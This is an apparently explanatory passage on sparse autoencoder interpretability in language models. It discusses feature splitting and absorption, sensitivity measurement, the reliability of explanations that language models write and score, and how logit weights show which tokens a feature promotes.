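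Bricken and colleagues attribute the base64 feature's low correlation with its proxy mostly to the proxy being too broad, since it also accepts hexadecimal, which writes numbers with the digits 0–9 and the letters A–F. Suppose the token "9F" accounts for one in 100,000 tokens. Its probability in random base64 is 1/4,096, about 24 times as high, so the proxy counts it as base64. The SAE has a separate feature for hexadecimal, A/1/3817. If we treat activations as on or off, a feature that was on at 14% of the tokens the proxy accepts, and at no others, would have a correlation of only 0.38 with the proxy. A low correlation is therefore compatible with Bricken and colleagues' view that the feature is quite specific to base64.

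These are favourable cases, chosen because their contexts are easy to define. They show that an SAE can find features with narrow, recognisable contexts, but not how common such features are.

### When several features share a context

Base64 also shows how an SAE's size affects sensitivity. The smallest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 features, has a single base64 feature, which seems to be on at every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 features has three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

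The three features divide the base64 context in a way that would be hard to guess in advance. A/1/2357 is active mainly on letters and A/1/2364 mainly on digits. This distinction helps prediction because the tokenizer merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is not followed by another digit. A/1/1544 seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It is active in base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

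If we label each of these features "base64", each fails to activate on some of the text its label covers. Many of these gaps disappear for A/1/2357 if we narrow its label to "letters in base64". Low sensitivity may therefore mean only that the label is too broad.

Bricken and colleagues found that features for mathematical and scientific text in a small SAE can both split and merge to form the features of a larger one, so splitting doesn't always follow a simple tree. The larger SAE replaces one feature for "the" in mathematical writing with several narrower ones, including one for "the" in text about machine learning.

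It may also be impossible for any single feature to match a given context exactly. With a ReLU encoder, a feature is on for every activation vector on one side of a flat boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs and proves that one feature can pick out that set exactly only if such a boundary separates it from all other inputs. Requiring several features to be on together can pick out more complicated regions, but still not every region. The paper also points out that the inputs that activate a unit are themselves a set, so whether we call the unit polysemantic depends partly on which sets our language has names for.

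### Absorption

Some features fail to fire in contexts that fit their label, even though no sensible narrower label would exclude those contexts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied these gaps in sensitivity using the first letter of a token, a context that needs no estimated proxy. They used public SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier that detects the letter from the residual stream.

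Some letters showed ordinary splitting. For example, one SAE has a feature for tokens that begin with lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with uppercase "L". To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the most useful feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a feature as part of a split if adding it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

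Feature 6510 in layer 3 seems to track tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on the token "short", even though the probe correctly identifies the token's first letter and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead.

The direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues set feature 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. When they removed the probe's direction from the feature's direction before setting the feature to zero, there was no significant effect. Feature 1085, the feature for "short", carried the first-letter information in place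 of feature 6510, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption.

The penalty on activation causes this. Let a be a unit vector for "starts with S", and let b be a perpendicular unit vector for the rest of what is distinctive about "short". Words such as "sand" contain a, and "short" contains a + b. An SAE with separate features for a and b needs two activations of 1 to reconstruct "short", for a total of 2. An SAE with a feature in the direction (a + b)/√2 needs only one activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct "short" perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty.

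This saving requires the "starts with S" feature to be off at "short". In coordinates along a and b, an encoder row of (1, −1) with no bias does this: it gives an activation of 1 at "sand", which is (1, 0), and 0 at "short", which is (1, 1). The feature's own direction can still be exactly a.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only with another, present in 25%. The SAE's unit for the more common feature stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present. It therefore missed a fifth of the inputs it should have detected, but it never activated by mistake, so the examples on its dashboard would all fit the label.

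In real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues counted a case of absorption when the probe identified the letter, the letter's own features were all off, and removing some other feature aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token. The count probably misses cases, because it excludes tokens where several features absorb the letter together or where the letter's main feature is still weakly on.

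In SAEs with few active features, the best feature for each letter tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity, while in SAEs with many it tended to have the reverse. No SAE matched the probes, so at least some of the errors come from the SAEs rather than from missing information in the model.

A penalty on the number of active features can also favour broad features over narrow ones. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers families such as fruit, with the members apple, banana and pear. Suppose k members are present at once, each at a distance α from a direction they share, and each active feature costs λ. Separate features cost kλ in total. A single feature for the family costs λ plus a reconstruction error of kα². The single feature is cheaper when

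λ > α² k/(k − 1)

Someone looking for a banana feature in such an SAE would find only a fruit feature, which has low specificity for bananas. Zhang found that in SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m, the gap between parent and child directions followed the order this formula predicts, both in the word families used to develop the test and in new ones.

An SAE that allows too few active features can also learn the wrong directions for them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five features, two of them present on average. An SAE with an average of two active features recovered all five. When the average was 1.8, the SAE mixed part of one feature's direction into the directions of the four that tended to occur with it. In a larger toy model, an SAE with too few active features had a squared error of 2.73, while the true features, held to the same number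 of activations, had an error of 4.88, so the SAE reconstructed its input better with wrong directions than it would have with the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active features. Such mixing could produce the slightly tilted features that Bricken and colleagues suspected of causing weak activations that don't fit the label.

### Sensitivity without a proxy

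Nobody can write a proxy for most features, but we can still test whether a feature activates on new texts similar to its examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones. They did not supply a label, so a bad label could not affect the result. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

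They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity, but some with clear interpretations did not. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9 out of 1, which would normally count as well understood, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) with 0.2 or less.

A text written by a language model may fail to activate a feature because the text is unsuitable. Tian and colleagues checked this by showing people 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their features, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts. The raters, who did not know which was which, judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature. The sample is small, but unsuitable texts are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

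Sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, depending on how many were active per token, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs showed the same trend. Absorption, which also increases with width, is one possible cause.

All these figures describe a favourable selection of features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, or that often stopped activating when they shortened its examples. This removed 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature SAEs and 51% from the 65,000-feature ones. Rare features and those that depend on long contexts are therefore largely absent, and the features that remained from the two sizes of SAE may not be comparable.

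In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of width from that of k, the number of features a TopK SAE keeps. They tested whether features in SAEs for GPT-2 stayed on when a text was paraphrased. For features that were active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497. Quadrupling the width from 3,072 to 12,288 made almost no difference.

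The proposed mechanism is competition between features near the cutoff. In one case, a feature ranked last of the 128 that the SAE kept. After a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content, it ranked 155th, so its activation became zero. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

These results don't overturn those of Tian and colleagues, who studied much wider SAEs and found that sensitivity rose slightly when more features were active. Huang and colleagues also measured sensitivity on the average activation vector of a whole text, rather than token by token. As they acknowledge, a paraphrase is not always a fair test, because some features respond to particular words. For example, a feature for the letters "coff" should stop activating when a paraphrase replaces "coffee" with "espresso".

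## How reliable are explanations written and scored by language models?

An SAE can have a million features, too many for anyone to read examples of each one. Researchers therefore usually have one language model, the explainer, write a description of each feature, and another, the scorer, test the description on texts the explainer did not see. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

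Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) first applied the method to neurons, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 examples of text with a neuron's activations and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation alone to predict the neuron's activations on other texts, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 (about 0.3%) got explanations that scored at least 0.8.

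*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether GPT-2 neurons activated on all the strings that refer to the concept in their explanation, and on no others. The error rates were high even for the most confident explanations. SAE features have proved easier to explain than neurons, but most of the problems with scoring remain.

### Writing the description

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline uses Llama 3.1 70B to write explanations. Each snippet the model receives has brackets around the active tokens and ends with a list of their activations. The researchers prompt the model to describe briefly what the examples have in common. They also tell it that it need not mention uninformative examples, which may encourage descriptions that make features seem more coherent than they are.

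The choice of snippets can make a large difference. For a feature that responds to "buffer", the strongest examples led to a description of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a description that also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". Accuracy at picking out activating texts was 93% with the wider description and 74% with the narrower one.

For another feature, the strongest examples worked better. They led to a description about food and leftovers that was 89% accurate, while the wider sample led to a vague one about words near prepositions and articles that was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing.

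### Scoring the description

Bills and colleagues used a method called simulation, in which the scorer predicts the unit's activation on each token. They tested explanations on a mixture of random text and the examples that activated the unit most strongly. A sparse feature is off in nearly all random text, so this mostly tests whether the scorer can tell large activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues instead took half their test snippets from across the feature's range of activations. For each feature, Anthropic's model Claude predicted activations on 540 tokens, in 60 snippets of nine tokens each. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

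Simulation is expensive, and Paulo and colleagues argue that it puts the emphasis in the wrong place. Because a feature is off on most tokens, they think a description should mainly tell us whether the feature is on, rather than how strongly. They proposed several cheaper tests, including two that other researchers have widely adopted:

- In detection, the scorer reads the description and a handful of texts, and decides which texts activate the feature.
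- In fuzzing, the texts have some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that fit the description.

Fuzzing and detection each cost less than a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Descriptions assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both.

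The same description can score very differently on different tests. One feature's description, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. When "is" was marked in a sentence, the scorer could recognise it as a linking verb. But almost any text contains such a verb, so the description did little to help the scorer identify which whole texts activated the feature. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognise a marked address, but it could not predict which parts of the address would activate the feature.

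People's ratings of 81 descriptions correlated best with fuzzing scores, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. However, van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable. When they only reworded the descriptions, the share of variation in fuzzing scores that came from stable differences between features was 0.24 and 0.27 in the two models they tested, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for detection.

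Detection was also unstable across fresh draws of examples from the same corpus, with its reliability falling to 0.18 and 0.07. Average scores changed much less, so a single run is more informative about a whole SAE than about any one of its features. Even the averages are a poor basis for comparing SAE designs. For simulation on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and SAE design for less than 7%.

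### Predicting the promoted tokens

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test whether a description predicts when a feature is active. Bricken and colleagues also tested whether a description predicts the feature's effect on the next token. They gave Claude a description written from activating examples, then showed it tokens and asked whether the feature should make each one more likely to come next. Half the tokens were among those the feature promotes most, and half were random.

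Given descriptions of when features and neurons are on, Claude tried to tell the tokens they promote from random ones. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, when guessing would give 50%. Knowing the answer for 48% of the tokens for features and 16% for neurons, and guessing the rest, would match these accuracies. Descriptions of when features are on therefore carry information about their outputs, at least in the one-layer model. But the random tokens made the test fairly easy, because someone who knew only that a feature responds to Arabic could separate Arabic tokens from random ones without knowing which Arabic tokens it promotes.

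Many current prompts give the promoted tokens to the explainer. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, used GPT-5.5 to describe features of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each feature, the prompt contains:

- the five contexts with the strongest activations
- five random contexts from the rest of the feature's activations
- the ten tokens the feature promotes most and the ten it suppresses most
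- the depth of the layer, as a hint about what kind of feature to expect.

Zhuo and colleagues added the random contexts because the contexts that activated a feature most strongly were often so similar that the explainer described only their surface pattern. They ask for a label of two to six words and ban vague phrases such as "science-related". A feature best described by its output gets a label such as "Say however". The explainer also rates its confidence, and it can answer "Uninterpretable" if neither the contexts nor the predicted tokens show a pattern.

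The usual scores make it hard to tell whether giving the explainer more information, such as promoted tokens, helps. In 2024, EleutherAI found that doing so did not significantly improve scores and tended to produce vaguer descriptions. But those scores measured only how well a description predicted activations, so a better account of the feature's output would have done little to raise them. Also, if the explainer has already read the promoted tokens, their agreement with its description is no longer independent evidence that the description is right.

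Explanations written from shorter prompts can vary widely. One type of prompt on Neuronpedia gives the explainer the most strongly activating token, 24 tokens of text around the maximum activation, and the ten most promoted tokens. For the same feature in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, one model's explanation was "con" and another's was "science/tech". The example shown with both explanations is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", which could suggest either one.

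### Easy negatives and vague labels

A detection score depends heavily on the texts that do not activate the feature, called negatives. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose we test three labels for this feature on 100 activating texts, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and on 100 negatives. The negatives are either all random, with none containing "stop", or all hard, with each containing "stop" after some other word. The table shows the accuracy of a scorer that applies each label perfectly.

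| Label | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

With random negatives, the vague label scores as well as the correct one and better than the label that is too narrow. With hard negatives, the vague label does no better than guessing. Random negatives are the usual choice, but a random text is unlikely to contain the word that would show the label is too vague.

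The order of the examples in a test can also reveal which ones activate the neuron. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulation benchmark lists each neuron's strongest examples first. A rule that ignores the explanation and always predicts activity in the first five examples produces predictions that have a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions, which used the explanations.

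When the researchers cut the test passages from natural text at random points, the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. A model that read the explanations scored 0.331 across 49 features, but 0.013 when the researchers shuffled the explanations between features. So explanations can carry information about their features, but a score is hard to interpret unless we know what a rule that ignores the explanations would score on the same test.

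Hard negatives can come from text that activates a similar feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on up to 50 activating examples, 50 random negatives, and 50 texts in which the feature is off but another with a similar direction is on. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat successful predictions on unseen texts as only moderate evidence for a description. For stronger evidence, they ask researchers to use hard negatives and counterexamples, and to show that the description distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

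Another approach is to have a model write new texts from the description and count how many activate the feature. When EleutherAI asked for ten texts per description, for a significant fraction of descriptions, none of the texts activated the feature. This test tends to expose descriptions that are too broad, such as "stop", because a model might write about a bus stop, which wouldn't activate the feature. It can't expose one that is too narrow, such as "stop after 'don't'", because every text that fits it would activate the feature. Ordinary activating examples can reveal that problem, since some of them won't fit the description.

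A model can also use the results to improve the description. Bills and colleagues had already raised scores by having GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples and then revise its explanations based on the neuron's activations on them. *SAGE* (2025) turns this into a loop for SAE features. One model proposes several explanations, another writes texts to test them, a third examines the feature's real activations on those texts, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine each explanation. The activations are measured, not generated by a language model, but the result still depends on which tests the models write.

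### When good scores are misleading

Even an accurate description may not identify its feature. The label "the word 'the'", for example, would fit every "the" feature that Bricken and colleagues found. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined a large public set of labels written by human experts and found that 82.1% of the features had labels that did not single them out. Since people wrote these labels, a better explainer model would not necessarily solve the problem. Scores that test one feature at a time can't detect it, so the paper proposes also scoring descriptions by how well they distinguish features from one another.

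The explainer and the scorer can also make the same mistake. If the examples given to both come from a corpus that rarely mentions coffins, the label "references to coffee" will get a high score even for the feature that Ronge and colleagues found to respond to "coff". Using different models to explain and score would not help, because the mistake comes from the examples.

A feature can also have a high score but low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found eight features with scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero, although in three cases the generated texts may have failed to activate the feature only because they began with the words meant to activate it. Conversely, most of the features they examined that scored 0.6 or less but had a sensitivity of at least 0.8 seemed interpretable. A low score may mean that the feature is bad, that its description is bad, or that the scorer failed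 to apply a good description.

### Bad features and bad explanations

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people tell these failures apart and used it to study all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of its activation range, and descriptions by three language models. Each description had scores for detection, fuzzing and similarity of meaning to the activating texts.

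Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with the tool and sorted between 85 and 106 features by hand into five categories. A classifier trained on each expert's judgments then sorted the rest. The table gives the resulting totals.

| Category | What it means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The descriptions match what the examples share | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
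| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By this count, between 45% and 51% of the features were well explained. Most of the others had noisy activation or incoherent splitting, which are failures of the SAE that no description could fix. The rest had explanations that missed syntax or context, which a better prompt might fix.

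Incoherent splitting was rare, but scores for single features can't reveal it. One feature activated on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", except "state", and another activated only on "state". Each description was faithful to its feature's examples, and an expert noticed the arbitrary gap only by comparing the two. This looks like the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in first-letter features.

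Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features with an automatic rule based on the scores and the similarity of feature directions. To check the results, one author, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, relabelled the 233 features that the experts had sorted by hand. The rule recognised only 10% of the noisy features and counted 58% of them as well explained, while the experts recognised 67% to 87% in their sessions. The rule's default cutoff may partly explain this, since it accepted an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

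The experts' totals are not very reliable either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the relabeled set, the categories the experts assigned by hand scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the categories from the classifiers scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The relabeled set contained many ambiguous features, which probably made the classifiers look worse than they were. Even so, we can't rely on the category of any one feature. The rough split between well-explained and noisy features is more credible because all three experts found similar proportions, though only for one SAE at one layer.

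The "noisy" label also includes features that are not useless. A quarter of each feature's examples came from its weakest activations, which often do not fit even a good interpretation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some "noisy" features may respond to several distinct things, and that others may be interpretable only from the tokens they promote.

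## Which next tokens does a feature's direction promote?

Activating contexts show when a feature is on. To find out what it contributes to the prediction, researchers usually start with its logit weights. A feature has one logit weight for each token in the vocabulary, which is how much one unit of the feature's activation directly raises or lowers that token's logit. Researchers can compute these weights from just the feature direction and the language model's matrices, without running the model on any text.

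### From a direction to one number per token

Consider a feature of the residual stream with direction d. When its activation is f, it contributes f × d to the vector x. Suppose the later layers leave this contribution alone, so that it reaches the end of the model unchanged. The model then normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a common form of the final normalisation as

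N(x) = Γx / r(x)

Γ multiplies each entry of x by its own learned factor, called a gain. The number r(x) is the root mean square of the entries, which measures the size of the vector. If u_v is token v's row of the unembedding, the token's logit is u_v · Γx / r(x), where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Since x is a sum of contributions, the feature's part of the logit is

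f × (u_v · Γd) / r(x)

The term in the first pair of brackets is the logit weight, which is the same in every text. The size r(x) varies by position, so researchers omit it or replace it with a fixed value.

For example, the direction d = (2, −1, 1) with gains of 0.5, 1 and 2 gives Γd = (1, −1, 2). The table shows the weights for a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Next token | Unembedding row | Logit weight | Weight minus the median |
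|---|---|---|---|
| sat | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| . | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| the | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| cat | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | −1 |

For the full stop, the sum is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 3. EleutherAI uses a simpler formula that multiplies the direction by the unembedding without normalising. In this example, that would rank "cat" above "the", unless the unembedding already included the gains.

The SAEs for the one-layer model are trained on MLP neuron activations, so Bricken and colleagues start with an extra step, multiplying a feature's direction by the MLP's output matrix to turn neuron values into a contribution to the residual stream. Then they subtract the mean of the entries, apply a fixed approximation of layer norm's scaling, and multiply by the unembedding.

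### Why only differences between weights matter

Suppose the logits without the feature are 3 for "sat", 1 for the full stop and 0 for the other two tokens. The feature then activates with a value of 2 at a position where r(x) is 4, so each token's logit changes by half that token's weight.

| Next token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | +0.5 | 81% | 69% |
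| . | +1.5 | 11% | 25% |
| the | +0.5 | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| cat | 0 | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The logit of "sat" rose, but its probability fell by 12 percentage points because the logit of the full stop rose more. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so we can interpret a single weight only by comparing it with others.

Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's weights so that their median is zero. A positive weight then means that the feature promotes that token more than a typical one. They use the median because a few very large weights hardly move it. In the example, the full stop's large weight raises the mean to 1.25, so subtracting the mean would have given "sat" and "the" weights of −0.25.

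For a given activation, the difference between two tokens' weights determines how much the feature changes the ratio of their probabilities. The weights of the full stop and "sat" differ by 2, so the feature changes the difference between their logits by 1 and multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e, about 2.7. Doubling the activation would square this factor, to about 7.4. Strong activations can therefore change the prediction far more than weak ones, even though the effect on the logits is proportional to the activation.

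### Reading the whole distribution

In a histogram of the Arabic feature A/1/3450's weights over the vocabulary, nearly all tokens form one large mode around zero, and a much smaller mode lies far to the right. The smaller mode contains Arabic characters and the tokens for the bytes D8 and D9, which often begin the two-byte codes of Arabic letters. Bricken and colleagues left extremely rare and unused tokens out of the histogram.

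The large mode has some width, so the feature slightly raises or lowers the logits of thousands of tokens unrelated to Arabic. Bricken and colleagues suspect that these small effects are interference from superposition, and that the model might do best if the weights for these tokens were all exactly zero.

The second copy of the language model provides a test of this idea. Its Arabic feature is active on nearly the same tokens as the first model's. The correlation between the two features' activations is 0.91, but the correlation between their logit weights is only 0.23. Arabic tokens have high weights in both models. The other tokens, which make up most of the vocabulary, have small weights that are largely unrelated between the two models, as we would expect if these weights came from accidents of training.

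A more extreme case is a pair of features that activate on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation keys such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Only the full stop, which is the correct next token, has a high weight in both models. Someone who compared all the logit weights would conclude that the features have opposite effects, even though both promote the full stop.

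For comparison, the neuron whose activations best match the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Many of its top tokens appear to be Russian and Korean. On the whole, Arabic tokens have weights only slightly above zero, and some are negative.

Most dashboards list only the ten or so most promoted tokens, which hides the shape of the distribution. Even if a direction's 50,000 token weights were meaningless and followed a bell curve, the ten largest would lie about 3.5 to 4 standard deviations above the mean, and a dashboard would list them just as it lists the Arabic tokens. The histogram would show that they are only the tail of the central mode.

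A short list can also make a feature look narrower than it is. Suppose a feature promotes all 2,000 tokens written in capitals, and the ten with the highest weights are two-letter abbreviations. A reader would probably call it an abbreviation feature. Colouring the histogram by a property such as "all capitals" would show the larger set, as colouring by script does for the Arabic feature.

A single token can be ambiguous, because the unembedding has one row for "bug" whether it means an insect or a fault in a program. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) splits each row into parts by training an SAE on the unembedding. After a sentence about a programmer who reproduced a crash and "filed a", the parts that most favoured "bug" over "insect" concerned software defects. In Qwen3.5-2B, the contributions of eight such parts per sense identified the intended sense of 20 ambiguous words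 with 90% accuracy, compared with 41% with shuffled training labels. A list of promoted tokens doesn't show these contributions, so we have to infer the sense of "bug" from its neighbours in the list.

### DNA, Hebrew and base64

The DNA feature's most promoted tokens all consist of the four DNA letters, such as "AGT" and "GCC". They form a separate mode, and the corresponding feature in the second model also promotes them. The Hebrew feature also has a second mode, which contains Hebrew characters and incomplete characters, including the byte D7, which begins the code of most Hebrew letters.

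The base64 feature, A/1/2357, has a second mode of tokens that rarely occur outside base64, but its weights fall gradually from these to ordinary tokens, with no clean gap. Bricken and colleagues explain this by how the tokens are used. Arabic script clearly identifies a token as Arabic, but a token such as "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. The model may already give "fr" a fair probability because of its other use, so a large additional increase could be a mistake. A feature without a separate second mode may therefore still have a clear output.

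Logit weights can also distinguish features that activate in similar contexts. The base64 features for letters (A/1/2357) and digits (A/1/2364) promote largely the same tokens, but the digit feature gives much lower weights to digits. This fits with the tokenizer merging neighbouring digits.

The smallest SAE for the one-layer model has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose that promotes general nouns such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". A larger SAE has narrower versions of this feature. The one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The promoted tokens are also more specific to each field, which suggests that the model uses the distinctions that the larger SAE draws.

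### What the calculation leaves out

A feature's effect also depends on its activation, so a large weight does not guarantee a large effect. In the four-token example, if the activation were 0.1 instead of 2, the feature would raise the probability of the full stop only from 11.0% to 11.5%. A list of promoted tokens is based on the weights alone, so it does not show whether the feature's activation is usually strong or always weak.

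Other features also affect the output. If a feature promotes a token only where others make that token extremely unlikely, the promotion has almost no effect. Bricken and colleagues raise both possibilities, and also note that their fixed approximation of the normalisation may be poor. After switching features off and measuring how the predictions changed, they concluded that none of the three was a problem for the features they studied.

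The normalisation affects the size of the changes more than their order. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that r(x) is positive and shared by all tokens, so dividing by it can't change their ranking. But the same activation has half the effect at a position where the vector is twice as large. The feature is also part of x, so turning it on slightly changes r(x) and therefore every token's logit.

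In a model with many layers, the most important thing logit weights leave out is usually the computation between the SAE and the end of the model. Logit weights apply the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding, to a feature direction. *U-Space* (2026) notes that the logit lens implicitly treats the layers in between as if they did nothing.

In 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens. It replaces the skipped layers with a matrix J, which describes how a small change at an intermediate layer changes the final residual stream. The researchers average J over a thousand prompts, over positions, and over the effects on the current and later positions. Multiplying d by J, then applying the normalisation and the unembedding, gives a new set of weights.

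For example, suppose a feature adds a vector a to the residual stream and the later layers then add 2b, so that Ja = a + 2b. If a token's unembedding row has a dot product of 0.1 with a and 1.5 with b (ignoring the gains), its ordinary weight is only 0.1, so the ordinary list would miss it, but its weight under the Jacobian lens is 0.1 + 2 × 1.5 = 3.1.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) already uses the method to list the tokens that a direction favours and disfavours most. These weights measure something slightly different from ordinary ones, because they include tokens that the model might produce much later. They are also averages, so they may not describe any one context well. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens gives noisy, mostly uninterpretable results.

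The choice of prompts to average over can matter a great deal. He and colleagues fitted one Jacobian lens to English text and another to Chinese text, then applied both to the same activation vectors in Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt. Lenses fitted to different samples of the same language gave different top tokens for at most 10% of prompts at that layer. A feature's top tokens under such a lens may therefore be English because the lens was fitted to English text. Ordinary logit weights avoid this problem because they aren't fitted to a corpus.

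### How many features point to a coherent group of tokens?

Liu and Deng tried to measure how common readable token lists are. They computed the logit weights of every feature in public SAEs for all layers of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. A feature counts as having a coherent list if it passes three tests:

- Spelling similarity. For each pair of the ten most promoted tokens, this is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer token. The edit distance is the number of characters we must insert, delete or replace to turn one token into the other. "Cold" and "coldest" score 1 − 3/7 = 0.57, while "cold" and "ice" score 0. The test uses the average over all pairs.
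- Embedding similarity. This is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens. It can recognise that "cold" and "ice" are related.
- Concentration. A softmax turns the 100 largest weights into probabilities, and the test uses their entropy, −Σ p ln p. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and ln 100, about 4.6, if all 100 have equal shares. Low values pass.

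One feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled", "coldest" and similar words. It passes all three tests at that model's cutoffs, scoring 0.32 for spelling (cutoff 0.19), 0.42 for embeddings (cutoff 0.33) and 0.08 for entropy (cutoff 0.55).

Liu and Deng normalise each direction on its own, so an entropy of 0.08 means that the feature would put nearly all the probability on one token if it acted alone at full strength. Its effect in a real text is much more diffuse because it shares the residual stream with many other features.

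The next table gives the average share of features per layer that passed all three tests. The last column is calculated differently, by multiplying the feature's encoder row by each token's embedding. The highest-scoring tokens are those most likely to activate the feature, at least in early layers, where the residual stream still resembles the embedding.

| Model | Coherent promoted tokens | Coherent input tokens |
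|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% |

These percentages, including "about a quarter", depend heavily on the cutoffs. The scores vary continuously, with no natural gap between good and bad lists, so Liu and Deng used a reasonable convention and set each cutoff for promoted tokens at the median score of a layer two thirds of the way through the model. Half the features in that layer therefore pass each test by construction. When they made the tests stricter by moving the cutoffs from the 25th percentile to the 75th, the share for both Gemma models fell from about 50% to 10%.

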